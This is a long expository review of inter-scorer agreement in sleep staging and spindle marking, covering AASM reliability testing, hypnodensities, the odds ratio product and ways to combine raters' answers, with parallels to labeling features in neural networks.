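AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* requires accredited sleep laboratories in the United States to compare every scorer with a reference specialist each quarter. The specialist is either the director or a staff physician board-certified in sleep medicine. The scorer and the specialist independently score 200 consecutive epochs from each of three recordings, marking sleep stages, breathing events, leg movements and arousals. Scorers may not see the specialist's answers or one another's. The requirement also applies to subcontractors and to people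 who score only a single recording.

The laboratory sets its own minimum for percent agreement. If a scorer falls below it, the quarterly report must explain what the laboratory will do about the inconsistency. The director signs the report and keeps it for at least five years.

Laboratories can meet the requirement through the AASM's online Inter-Scorer Reliability program, the source of Rosenberg and Van Hout's data. Every month the program offers 200 epochs that the AASM has already scored. Participants can measure how long an event lasts, switch between one-epoch and four-epoch views, and receive a report of their agreement with the AASM's scores. Each monthly test also counts toward continuing education, so the program both trains and audits scorers. Participation has grown very large, with an average of 6,818 raters per epoch in the program data used by Tripathi (2025).

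A laboratory that tests its staff only against its own director's scoring can't detect a habit that the director shares, and may teach it to new scorers. The online program gives every laboratory the same outside reference, so a laboratory can find such a habit by checking where its scorers lose points.

Percent agreement alone may not reveal that a scorer is getting a rare stage wrong. In Nikkonen and colleagues' recordings, N1 made up 6.8% of epochs by majority vote. A scorer who called all of these N2 and otherwise matched the reference would get 93%, well above the average in Rosenberg and Van Hout's study. The percentage is also imprecise when the test is short. If a scorer's true agreement is 83%, a 200-epoch test has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, and probably more because neighboring epochs are related. Agreement on each stage over a year's 2,400 epochs would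 be a better basis for deciding when to retrain a scorer.

It is unclear how much the tests improve scoring. Rosenberg and Van Hout's 82.6% is an average over all participants, and it doesn't show whether people scored better after a year of tests than at the start. Rosenberg and Van Hout note that the figure is close to earlier figures for agreement between experts. The program may therefore help ordinary scorers reach or keep that level, but there is little sign that it helps them exceed it.

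### Measuring the signal with software

Because so many N2/N3 disagreements arise from measurement, Deng and colleagues tried using software to help measure the waves. They took 951 epochs on which the centers had disagreed because a sign was close to a threshold or to the middle of the epoch. One technologist from each country marked key points on the waves, such as peaks and edges, taking no more than five seconds. Software calculated the waves' height, frequency, duration and position, and the researchers derived the stage from those values. The two technologists' marks now led to the same stage in 717 epochs, or 75%.

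This figure may overstate the software's benefit, because the researchers had selected only epochs with no initial agreement. Two people who tossed a coin between the two disputed stages would have agreed on half of them. The study also had no comparison group that rescored the epochs without the software. Still, the result suggests that measurement can settle many borderline cases. In the other quarter of epochs, the technologists marked the waves differently enough to change the stage, so they disagreed about what the software should measure.

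If the benefit were real and carried over to routine scoring, the measurements would resolve about 23% of the disagreements that Deng and colleagues inspected. Agreement between the two centers would rise from 82% to about 86% if the measurements didn't create new disagreements elsewhere.

In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022) had twelve experts score sleep stages, leg movements, breathing events and arousals, with five recordings for each task, once by eye and once with a semi-automatic procedure. The experts agreed with each other more and scored faster when they used the semi-automatic procedure.

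Such help can raise agreement by letting scorers measure more accurately or by giving them all the same suggestion. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, technicians had a κ of 0.35 when working as usual and 0.77 when they saw an AI system's predicted stages. Some of that gain probably came from technicians accepting the same prediction, whether or not it was right. Deng and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the software proposes no stage and each technologist decides independently where a wave begins and ends.

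### Disagreements that survive rules and training

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause of 3,156 disagreements between their two centers. All the scorers had at least two years of experience with the manual.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent mistake | 33.3% | A scorer gives a long run one stage and misses an exception |
| Value close to a threshold | 29.2% | Slow waves total about six seconds |
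| Influence of neighboring epochs | 18.1% | A dispute over one N2 epoch spreads to those after it |
| Unclear wave | 8.8% | A possible K complex has an irregular shape |
| Confusion of arousal and wake | 7.6% | A scorer marks an epoch with long arousals as W |
| Conflicting electrodes | 2.2% | Slow waves are tall enough on only one side of the head |
| Sign near the middle of the epoch | 0.9% | An arousal straddles the two halves |

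Training and feedback should help most with the apparent mistakes, which Deng and colleagues attribute partly to fatigue or carelessness. These made up a third of all disagreements, a large share for such experienced scorers. But Deng and colleagues classified the disagreements themselves, and some of what they saw as mistakes may have been defensible readings.

Some confusion of arousal and wake may be a habit left over from the 1968 manual, which allowed scorers to count an arousal as wake. The AASM manual doesn't support this, but some scorers still did it in a study under the 2014 rules.

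The rules cause some disagreements to spread from one epoch to the next. If one scorer sees a spindle and another doesn't, the first may continue N2 through several featureless epochs while the second scores them all as N1. A single difference in judgment is then counted as many disagreements. Deng and colleagues suggest that scorers stage only the epochs with definite signs and let software fill in the rest, which would make the original disagreement easier to find.

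Most of the remaining disagreement is between neighboring stages. N1 accounted for about 8% of Deng and colleagues' epochs but was one of the two disputed stages in 48% of the disagreements. Another 36% were between N2 and N3. Nikkonen and colleagues' ten scorers all chose N1 for 141 epochs in 50 nights, which was 4% of the epochs that the majority scored as N1. For the other stages, the proportion was around half. N1 is a short transitional stage with few signs of its own. In *The visual scoring of sleep in adults*, the AASM's reviewers had already found low reliability for N1's predecessor under the 1968 rules.

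When Nikkonen and colleagues merged N1 and N2 into one stage of light sleep, agreement between pairs of scorers rose from 79.1% to 83.7%. They suggest reconsidering whether N1 should remain a separate stage. Merging the two stages would not make anyone better at reading the signal, and it would remove information from the record, so the decision depends on whether doctors use the distinction.

The rules may also fit some sleepers poorly. Researchers have questioned whether the AASM rules suit intensive care patients, whose sleep is often severely disrupted (Reinke, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-rater disagreement in manual scoring of intensive care unit sleep data*). In most sleep studies of critically ill patients, researchers report difficulty setting up, processing and scoring the recordings.

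## Telling ambiguous cases from rater error

Deng and colleagues judged a third of the disagreements between their two centers to be mistakes, but they could do this only by inspecting each epoch afterward. A more reliable method is to change one condition and rate the item again. If a rater made a slip, rerating should correct it. If the manual was unclear, a better rule should resolve the disagreement, and if the raters had too little evidence, more evidence should. If they still disagree after all these steps, the item probably lies between categories.

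| Source of disagreement | Staging an epoch | Applying the label "words for lateness" | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A scorer marks a long run as N2 and misses an awakening | A rater overlooks "overdue" in an excerpt | The same person rates the item again |
| Gap in the rules | No rule fixes where a blurred slow wave begins | No rule covers belated birthday cards | Someone writes the rule, and raters try again |
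| Missing evidence | A loose electrode hides the eye movements | The card came on the 14th, but the excerpt omits the birthday | Raters get another signal or a longer excerpt |
| Item between categories | The sleeper is drifting from wake into N1 | A project is "cutting it close" | The disagreement survives the other tests |

van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues (2022), in *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging*, use a two-way division from statistics and machine learning. As de Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli explain in *Automated sleep staging algorithms* (2022), aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and is irreducible for a given measurement setup. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training or data may reduce it. The qualification about the setup matters, because an epoch that nobody can stage from one electrode may be easy with two. A laboratory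 also has to know whether to retrain the scorer, rewrite the rule or add the electrode, and for that purpose the four causes are more useful than the two terms.

### Running the tests

A second rating is most informative when the scorer can't see or remember the first. A scorer who made a careless mistake will usually correct it. If two scorers disagree and each repeats their first answer, they are probably following different rules. A scorer who switches back and forth between stages can't tell them apart on the available evidence.

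*Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (Bakker, Ross and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a 2016 study by Magdy Younes and others. Two technologists scored 56 nights, edited their own scores months later, and then edited a computer's scores for the same nights. All six scorings matched on 66% of epochs. Few of the mismatches came from error or bias. Most of them (82%) came from equivocal epochs, on which a technologist had changed an earlier answer or accepted a different one from the computer. Equivocal epochs made up 28% of a night on average, with a range of 3% to 76%. Because the technologists were editing rather than scoring afresh, they may have left some old answers alone out of inertia and accepted some of the computer's out of deference.

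Low agreement alone is poor evidence that a case is ambiguous. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* describes two recordings on which a staging model had fairly low confidence and agreed poorly with the first human rater (κ of 0.26 and 0.32). When a second rater reassessed the recordings, κ rose to about 0.50 and 0.55. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the first rater's scoring, although a lot remained.

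Gaps in the rules are harder to test for, because sleep centers fill them with their own practices. According to *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, each center usually adds national or in-house practices to the AASM manual. In one of Bakker and colleagues' datasets, two scorers from the same center agreed best with each other (κ of 0.78), but one of them ranked second-lowest of the twelve scorers in agreement with the panel's majority. A fair test of a new rule therefore needs raters who didn't help write it.

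The most striking result on missing evidence comes from *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features* (Younes and Hanly, 2016). Younes and Hanly began with two technologists' scores for 56 nights, which agreed on 78.9% of epochs. They then revised each set separately, using software that measured sleep depth and the duration of slow waves and marked spindles and K complexes. Agreement rose to 96.5%. Some of that gain was inevitable because they revised both sets with the same measurements. The revision also gave about 7% of epochs a stage that no technologist had chosen in any of seven scoring sessions, which Younes and Hanly count as errors.

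This result shows a weakness in the last test, because a sharp threshold and a precise measurement can settle the stage of nearly any epoch. Software that finds 5.9 seconds of slow waves in one epoch and 6.1 in the next will score them as N2 and N3, even though they hardly differ. The scorers now agree, but both epochs are still close to the boundary. A laboratory that wants to know which epochs are borderline has to keep the measurement along with the stage.

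Sometimes an item is ambiguous because it is too long. An epoch with fifteen seconds of wake followed by fifteen of light sleep contains two clear states, and splitting it would resolve the ambiguity. *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* sets out rules for scoring five-second pieces. If a piece lacks any characteristic sign, the scorer infers N1, N2 or REM from the surrounding pieces and adds the note "without characteristics", so that later readers can tell which stages the scorer saw and which were inferred.

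### The hypnodensity

The usual chart of a night, the hypnogram, has one stage per epoch. A hypnodensity instead gives each epoch a probability for every stage. With a panel of $R$ scorers, of whom $n_{t,s}$ choose stage $s$ for epoch $t$, the probability is

$$p_{t,s} = \frac{n_{t,s}}{R}$$

*Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) shows an epoch that seven of twelve experts scored as N2, four as N1 and one as W. The single W could be a mistake, but the four N1s almost certainly aren't all mistakes. If each scorer independently made mistakes on 5% of epochs, four or more of the twelve would err together on only about 0.2% of epochs.

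Adding up a stage's probabilities over the night gives its average duration across the panel. For the same sleeper, this average was 78 minutes for N1, compared with 62 in a hypnogram built from majority votes. The hypnogram's total is lower because N1 often gets a few votes without winning, and majority voting doesn't count them.

Few clinics can afford a panel, so Bakker and colleagues tested whether software could estimate the probabilities. They used Somnolyzer, a Philips product, and six of the nine authors worked for Philips. The software was trained on 588 other recordings, scored by a pool of thirty experts. They ran it on three datasets that panels had already scored. Dataset A came from women aged 40 to 57, dataset B from one clinic's patients with a wide range of sleep apnea, and dataset C from three clinics. For the κ values in the table, they compared each human scorer with every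 other scorer, did the same for the software, and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Recordings | Scorers | Epochs with unanimous stage | κ, human scorers | κ, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 6 | 46% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| B | 15 | 9 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 32% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The software agreed with individual scorers slightly better than they agreed with one another. One would expect this from a system trained on many people's answers, since its output should be close to the typical answer, while each scorer has habits that others don't share.

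The researchers compared the software's probabilities with the panel's. The ICC was 0.91 in every dataset. The many easy epochs raise this figure because their probabilities are near 0 or 1, which spreads the values widely. For N1, where the panels were most divided, the ICC was between 0.72 and 0.74. The software is therefore a good guide to how a panel would split overall, but a weaker one for N1, the stage where the split matters most.

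Bakker and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is the norm in sleep staging. They fitted the curve $y = 98x^{-0.44}$ to the percentage of epochs on which $x$ scorers all agree, and it falls below 25% at 24 scorers. But one scorer's error is enough to break unanimity. If no epoch were ambiguous and each of twelve scorers independently mislabeled 5% of epochs, they would still be unanimous on only 54%. Counting every epoch without a unanimous vote as ambiguous also puts a 23-to-1 vote in the same category as a 12-to-12 vote.

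The shape of the curve is better evidence, because it implies that disagreements cluster in particular epochs, which careless slips alone would be unlikely to produce. The curve implies that two scorers agree on about 72% of epochs. If disagreement were equally likely in every epoch, twelve scorers would be unanimous on about 14% of them, but in dataset C they were unanimous on 32%.

A hypnodensity doesn't show why scorers disagree on those epochs. In the recording with the N1 example, three scorers found no N3 all night and another found 67 minutes. Anderer and colleagues suggest that each scorer has a personal template for a slow wave and uses it to stage sleep. They reproduced the range of stage durations among eight scorers by changing Somnolyzer's sensitivity in five steps. A probability of 0.6 for N3 may therefore mean that 60% of the panel had a lenient template, and a clearer rule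 might remove the disagreement. Anderer and colleagues also cite work by Huijben and others showing that software trained on human scores reproduces those scorers' disagreements. Software trained on a different group's scores could give the same sleeper different probabilities.

The probabilities also lose the connection between neighboring epochs, as van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modeling the Impact of Inter-Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics*. If half a panel scores a ten-minute stretch entirely as N3 and the other half scores it entirely as N2, the hypnodensity is 0.5 for each stage throughout. Drawing a stage at random for each epoch from these probabilities would nearly always give between three and seven minutes of N3, although every scorer reported either none or ten. Their model instead generates several complete hypnograms for one recording. It matched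 scorers' disagreement about nightly totals better than methods that treat epochs separately. With human raters, a simpler remedy is to keep each person's answers as well as the averages.

### Measuring depth without stages

Younes has a more basic objection to forced stages. *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine Rules* (Younes, Kuna and colleagues, 2018) compared ten technologists' scoring of 70 women's recordings, apparently the same ones as in dataset A. The technologists scored N3 in epochs where software measured anywhere from 3 to 17 seconds of slow waves, although the rule requires six. For an average recording, the 5th and 95th percentiles of their N3 times differed by 14% of total sleep time, or almost an hour in a night of six and a half hours. Virtually every woman could have received a very low or a very high N3 time, depending on who scored her recording. One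 scorer's division of non-REM sleep into three stages is therefore weak evidence of how deeply someone slept.

Sleep depth varies within a stage, so a second problem would remain even if scoring were perfect. *New insights and potential clinical implications of the odds ratio product* (Younes, 2023) reviews a continuous alternative to stages, the odds ratio product (ORP), which Younes and others introduced in 2015. The ORP runs from 0, very deep sleep, to 2.5, full wakefulness, with a new value every three seconds. Software measures the EEG's power in four frequency ranges and ranks each from 0 to 9 against 56 reference recordings, which produces a four-digit pattern. A table gives the percentage of that pattern's occurrences that fell in wake epochs or arousals, and dividing the percentage by 40 gives the ORP.

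The main evidence for the ORP is that it predicts how easily people wake. Across ORP levels, the average chance of an arousal or awakening in the next 30 seconds followed the ORP closely ($r^2$ of 0.98 in patients and 0.99 in healthy adults). Averaging hides the scatter of single epochs, so these figures don't mean that the ORP predicts individual awakenings that well. People became harder to wake as slow-wave power rose, but only up to about the level at which scorers begin to mark N3. Some N2 is therefore as deep as N3, and a night without N3 may still contain deep sleep.

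The ORP also has a range for epochs between wake and sleep, from 1.00 to 1.75. In that range, two expert scorers were about as likely to disagree as to agree on either wake or sleep, and Younes calls these epochs transitional. The scale still depends on human judgment, because people decided which reference epochs counted as wake.

Clinicians can reply that they have to make a diagnosis, which a number on a continuous scale doesn't let them do by itself. *Sleep Stage Scoring* defends the staging rules for their uniformity and simplicity. Younes's figures support the clinicians. Average ORP in non-REM sleep was 0.81 in people with neither apnea nor insomnia and 0.93 in people with severe apnea, but the ranges overlapped widely (0.49 to 1.22 and 0.58 to 1.35). He acknowledges that no clear line separates health from disease, and that prospective studies should come before clinical use.

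A single final label can still be derived from probabilities. The scoring software Somnolyzer does this by first deciding between wake and sleep. If an epoch has probabilities of 0.40 for W, 0.25 for N1 and 0.35 for N2, W is the most likely single stage, but sleep is more likely overall, at 0.60, so the software assigns N2. The probabilities can't be recovered from that label, and they can be worth keeping. Anderer and colleagues describe a classifier that used unusual mixtures of stages, along with more conventional signs, to identify one type of narcolepsy with 91% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

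How many categories clinicians need also depends on the diagnosis. A home test without any sleep staging is enough to diagnose sleep apnea, according to *Is it time to let go of sleep staging in the clinic*, from AAST, a professional association for sleep technologists.

### Three features that one label doesn't fit

Raters of model features can disagree about whether a text fits a label or about which label fits the feature. The same tests work for both kinds of disagreement. Of the three cases below, the first calls for a graded label, the second for several labels, and the third for withholding the label.

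Suppose raters check twenty texts from each third of feature 4127's activation range. "Words for lateness" fits 19 of the texts with strong activation, 11 with medium activation and 3 with weak activation. Rating the texts again gives the same results, adding a rule about birthday cards changes the rating of only one or two texts, and another batch of weakly activating texts is just as mixed. This feature should get a graded label that gives "words for lateness" with 95%, 55% and 15% for the three ranges. Even 15% is informative if only 1% of ordinary texts mention lateness, but it is too low to treat weak activation as proof of the topic. Such features are probably common, since people in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test did worse on weak activations.

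These percentages describe texts, whereas those in a panel's hypnodensity describe raters. Mixing the two would be a serious mistake in the next case.

Suppose another feature is active on baking recipes and on citations of court cases. One rater, whose examples are mostly recipes, writes "baking", and another writes "legal citations". Both are right about the texts they saw, so a label of "0.5 baking, 0.5 legal citations" would make this look like uncertainty when it isn't. If both raters saw all the examples, each would report both topics. Before accepting two labels, they should check whether a single pattern explains both. Recipes and citations are both full of abbreviations, such as "tbsp." and "v.", so the raters could test the feature on unrelated texts containing "approx." and "Dr.". If the feature is active there too, "abbreviations" may be the better label.

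A feature that is active on two distinct kinds of text should get a label for each, reported with the share of active texts it covers and its score on new texts. This is better than following the sleep manual's rule of choosing the dominant category. If 60% of the active texts were baking recipes and 40% were citations, the label "baking" would miss two in five. But a long enough list of labels will fit any set of examples, so every added label should have to predict activity on texts that the rater hasn't seen.

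The third case is Paulo and colleagues' feature that promoted words associated with reputation but whose activating texts had no simple description. Raters who see only those texts will probably write different labels. A second attempt or a clearer instruction would not help much, and more texts of the same kind may not help either. The useful evidence comes from intervening on the feature. The record should therefore have separate fields for the input ("no adequate label") and the output ("promotes words associated with reputation"). With only one field, raters would feel pressure to invent a topic for the input or to present the effect on the output as a description of the activating texts.

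"No adequate label" should mean that someone looked at enough evidence and found no pattern. A feature with only eight known active texts needs a different entry, "not enough evidence", because further searching could still produce a label. Sleep scorers once had a similar entry, "movement time", in their 1968 manual. Raters could also withhold labels to avoid hard work, so a second person should independently try to label a sample of the features the first left unlabeled. If the second person's labels predict activity on new texts, the first rater gave up too early.

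## Consensus, adjudication and reference panels

A hypnogram records one stage per epoch, and a test for scorers needs one right answer per item, so when several people have rated the same item, someone has to turn their answers into one. Every method for doing this removes some errors and leaves others.

### Majority vote

Taking the most common answer works well when raters make errors independently. If three such raters are each right 87% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority answer is right 95% of the time.

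With more than two categories, the most common answer may not have a majority. Nikkonen and colleagues give the example of an epoch that five of ten scorers stage as wake (W), three as N1 and two as N2. It counts as wake, although half the panel thought the person was asleep. They broke ties by choosing whichever tied stage came first in the order W, N1, N2, N3, R, which they describe as arbitrary, so every tie between wake and a sleep stage counts as wake.

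Majority voting does not correct an error that most raters share. If two of three raters have learned to count "late afternoon" as a phrase about lateness, the majority will count it every time.

### Weighting raters by accuracy

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to give better raters more weight without knowing the right answers. Their procedure starts from the majority vote and treats it as provisionally correct. From these answers it estimates each rater's habits, such as how often a scorer chooses N2 when the answer is N1. It then uses the habits to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If $r_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on item $i$, the probability that the item belongs to category $k$ is

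$$P(c_i = k \mid \text{answers}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,r_{ij}}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of items in category $k$ and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,l}$ is the chance that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, that one rater is right 95% of the time, and that two others are right 70% of the time. If the good rater says yes and the others say no, the probability of yes is still 78%.

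The procedure does not have the true labels, so it estimates each rater's accuracy from their agreement with the others. In the "late afternoon" case, two raters agree because they share a mistake, so the procedure rates the third, who is right, as less accurate. It also needs many answers from each rater. Researchers have proposed many other statistical methods for the same task, and Sheshadri and Lease built an open benchmark, SQUARE, because few studies had compared them.

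### Two votes out of three for a rare concept

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues faced this problem with labels for neurons in vision models. Most earlier studies had shown people the images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the label fitted them. The label "animal" would pass that test for a neuron that responds only to lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation, over a whole image collection, between the neuron's activity and the presence of the labeled concept. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say which images contained the concept.

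In a pilot with five neurons, about 13% of the workers' answers were wrong when checked against the collection's own labels. The researchers had picked neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the error rate for vaguer labels is probably higher.

To combine the answers they used Bayes' rule. Let $\beta$ be the prior, which is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has looked at it, and let $\eta$ be the error rate. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

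$$P = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, two yes votes out of three give a probability of about 6% that the true answer is yes. The calculation is (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13) / (0.01 × 0.87² × 0.13 + 0.99 × 0.13² × 0.87) = 0.00098/0.01554. With three yes votes, the probability is about 75%.

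A majority vote would have accepted both cases. If 100 of 10,000 texts fit a label, the majority of three such raters would accept 95 of those 100, along with 458 that don't fit, so only 17% of the accepted texts would fit the label. Each rater is fairly accurate, but false alarms outnumber true cases because 99 texts don't fit for every one that does. Requiring all three raters to agree would remove most of the false alarms but also miss 34 of the 100 texts that fit.

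The result depends heavily on how common the concept is and which kind of mistake raters make. The last column of the table uses the two-rater example from the discussion of κ, in which each rater misses 30% of true cases and wrongly accepts 1% of the others.

| Yes votes out of three | 1% prior, 13% errors both ways | 50% prior, 13% errors both ways | 1% prior, 30% misses, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
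| 1 | 0.2% | 13% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Two votes out of three can therefore mean a probability of 6% or 94% for the same rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues assume a single error rate for both kinds of mistake. Dawid and Skene's method estimates a separate rate for each, which is a strong reason to prefer it for rare features when each rater has judged enough texts.

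All these figures assume that raters err independently. If 2% of the texts that don't fit were look-alikes that every rater wrongly accepts, such as "late afternoon", and each rater's overall error rate stayed at 13%, a text with three yes votes would fit about 24% of the time. The formula gives 75%. Adding raters would not help, because a very large panel would accept all 198 look-alikes along with the 100 true cases, and the formula would give each of them a probability close to 100%.

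### Choosing which items to rate

A small random sample of images may contain no examples of a rare concept such as lizards, so most of the money spent on random images is wasted. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which means choosing informative items more often and correcting for it afterward. They favored images that activated the neuron strongly and were classified as containing the concept by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They weighted each image in proportion to $p/q$, its chance of selection under random sampling divided by its actual chance. This gave about the same accuracy as random sampling at a thirtieth of the cost.

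Bayesian aggregation cut the cost by roughly another factor of five, but only when SigLIP's estimate for each image served as the prior. A flat prior of 1% did about as well as a majority vote, probably because importance sampling had made true cases common among the images raters saw, so 1% was much too low for many of them. The middle column of the table shows that a majority vote is reasonable when half the items are true cases.

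The two savings cut the cost of the main study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 images per pair and two workers per image. The drawback is that SigLIP influenced both the choice of images and the final answers, and Linear Explanations, the labeling method that came first, had used SigLIP to write its labels. Linear Explanations also came first with the flat prior, but by a smaller margin. On one of the two vision models, its average correlation with that prior was 0.178, against 0.158 for the runner-up, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013.

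A similar study of language models could choose the texts with a judge model that takes little compute to run. The study should then use a different model, or no model, for the prior.

### Marking sleep spindles

Sleep spindles resemble feature activations more closely than sleep stages do, because they are short and fairly rare, and the scorer has to find where each one starts and stops. In *Factors affecting discrepancies between scorers in manual sleep spindle detections* (Tamamoto, Fujie and colleagues, 2024), two scorers with ten and seven years of experience marked spindles in the same ten nights under the AASM definition. One marked an average of 538 spindles a night and the other 1,276, and κ was 0.41.

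The two scorers disagreed mostly because one was stricter than the other. The lenient scorer marked 80% of the time that the strict scorer had marked as spindles, but the strict scorer marked only 31% of the time that the lenient one had. When Tamamoto and colleagues compared both scorers with software that detects spindles by their amplitude, the strict scorer matched it best at a threshold of 11 microvolts and the lenient one at 8. No way of combining their marks can establish which threshold is right. If a panel has three lenient members and two strict ones, a majority vote gives the lenient answer, and replacing one lenient member with a strict one could reverse it.

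Larger groups have marked spindles online. *Massive online data annotation, crowdsourcing to generate high quality sleep spindle annotations*, by Lacourse, Yetton and colleagues (2020), describes MODA, a dataset of stretches of N2 sleep from 100 younger and 80 older people. Sleep technologists marked spindles in recordings from both age groups, and 18 researchers and 695 untrained online workers also marked those from the younger group. Everyone saw a single EEG channel in 25-second pieces and rated their confidence in each mark.

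Lacourse and colleagues counted each mark as 1, 0.75 or 0.5, depending on whether the scorer's confidence was high, medium or low, and counted no mark as 0. They averaged these values at each moment of the recording and kept the stretches where the average exceeded a threshold. For the technologists, the best threshold was 0.2 in the younger group and 0.35 in the older one, both far below a majority. In the younger group, one high-confidence mark among four technologists was enough. For the researchers, the best threshold was zero, so a mark by any one of them was enough.

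This is the reverse of the lesson from Oikarinen and colleagues, because the raters made different kinds of mistakes. Most of the researchers marked spindles cautiously. The spindles they marked were usually in the technologists' consensus, so a lone mark was good evidence, though they missed many others. Oikarinen and colleagues modeled the Mechanical Turk workers as giving a false alarm on 13% of the images without the concept. At that rate, a lone yes is nearly worthless as evidence of a rare concept. A study of feature labels should therefore measure misses and false alarms before setting a voting threshold.

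Lacourse and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reference spindles a scorer finds with the share of the scorer's marks that are in the reference. The pooled marks of untrained workers scored about 0.8 against the technologists' consensus on the younger group. Individual technologists averaged 0.76 when each was compared with a consensus of the others. Lacourse and colleagues also report that in an earlier project by Warby and others, the untrained group and the average expert both scored 0.67.

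Accuracy leveled off with panels of two to four technologists or researchers, or three to ten untrained workers. *Sleep spindle detection based on non-experts* recommends at least six untrained people for N2 sleep and nine for N3. Weighting each person by accuracy would have been difficult in MODA, because half of the technologists who scored the younger group viewed ten or fewer pieces.

The signal shown on screen can affect agreement between scorers more than their training does. In *Expert and crowd-sourced validation of an individualized sleep spindle detection method*, untrained workers had an F1 score of 0.81 against one expert. Lacourse and colleagues report that the two experts in that dataset scored only 0.54 against each other. One of them had viewed a signal filtered to show only the spindle frequencies, while the other had viewed much the same signal as the workers.

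The MODA thresholds are partly circular. Lacourse and colleagues chose the thresholds at which individual technologists best matched the consensus of the other technologists, so a spindle that technologists generally overlook would never enter the reference. *Automatic sleep spindle detection* suggests that many of the "false positives" of detection software may be real spindles that experts missed. Lacourse and colleagues acknowledge that their spindles are true only in the sense that many experts agree on them, and they invite others to set different thresholds. The choice matters because developers still use the MODA consensus for spindle detectors such as the one in *From sleep staging to spindle detection* (2026).

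### Discussion and deference

Discussion, unlike voting, lets raters correct a slip or point out evidence that a colleague overlooked. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied such discussions of sleep stages in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. They began with three technologists in one room. The group sometimes favored its most dominant member, or the one who seemed most expert, and jokes about each other's scoring style distracted them from the epoch they were scoring. Some disputes ended without argument once someone changed the scale of the display. Perceived experience still had an influence when the discussion took place by video call.

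For the main study, the discussion moved online and everyone's name and background were hidden. Thirty-six experts formed twelve panels of three. The members of each panel independently scored one night, then took turns reviewing every disputed epoch. To submit a stage, a reviewer had to cite at least one of 36 rules based on the scoring manual and indicate how far the epoch met the rule's conditions. Later reviewers saw these reasons.

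The panels disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 epochs. After three rounds of adjudication, 1,667 of those (37%) remained unresolved, and full agreement had risen from 56% to 84% of all epochs. Disagreement about whether slow waves were present was the strongest predictor of a lasting dispute, as one might expect from scorers who measure these waves differently. Adjudication also changed figures that doctors use, such as the share of sleep scored as REM, which fell on average, with changes ranging from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points.

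The experts trusted the final hypnogram more than their own first attempt, but the study had no outside standard for checking whether it was more accurate. Hiding names also doesn't remove all pressure to conform. The screen showed how many panel members had chosen each stage, so a lone dissenter knew they were outnumbered, and an epoch counted as resolved only when all three agreed. Dissenters may have changed their minds on some of the 2,876 resolved epochs and simply given in on others. Asking them to score the same epochs again in private, some weeks later, would help show which epochs they had changed their minds about.

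Some evidence from other tasks suggests that discussion improves accuracy. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, found that it can make online workers more accurate at classifying texts, a task much like applying a feature label. The 2019 paper cites a study of eye photographs in which experts missed fewer cases of disease through discussion than through a majority vote.

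A senior adjudicator is quicker than a panel, but makes one person's habits the standard. *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* (2026) describes four experienced scorers from different institutions who first had to match a lead scorer. The usual target was 85% agreement on each stage, and recordings with frequent disagreements were rescored in up to about four rounds. This makes the data more consistent, but the four may agree because they share the lead scorer's habits, as in a laboratory that tests its staff only against its own director.

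### An expert panel and a crowd of thousands

The AASM's testing program for scorers combines discussion with voting on a very large scale. Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset*, analyzed 57 of its recordings, each with 200 selected epochs. They describe a reference panel of five experts, some of whom had contributed to the scoring manual. The AASM describes a panel of a technologist, an educator and a physician, who review and discuss any record without initial consensus. The program's users, mainly technicians and trainees, made up the "crowd". An average of 6,818 of them scored each epoch, and the most common answer became the crowd's answer.

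Tripathi and colleagues also had the epochs scored by three experienced technicians from one university laboratory and by CAISR, a program trained on recordings from more than 21,000 people. The table gives each scorer's κ with the panel. For the three event tasks, the second column gives the share of epochs that contained an event.

| Task | Epochs with an event | Crowd | Single technicians | CAISR |
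|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | – | 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arousals | 8.4% | 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Breathing events | 10.7% | 0.78 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.34 |
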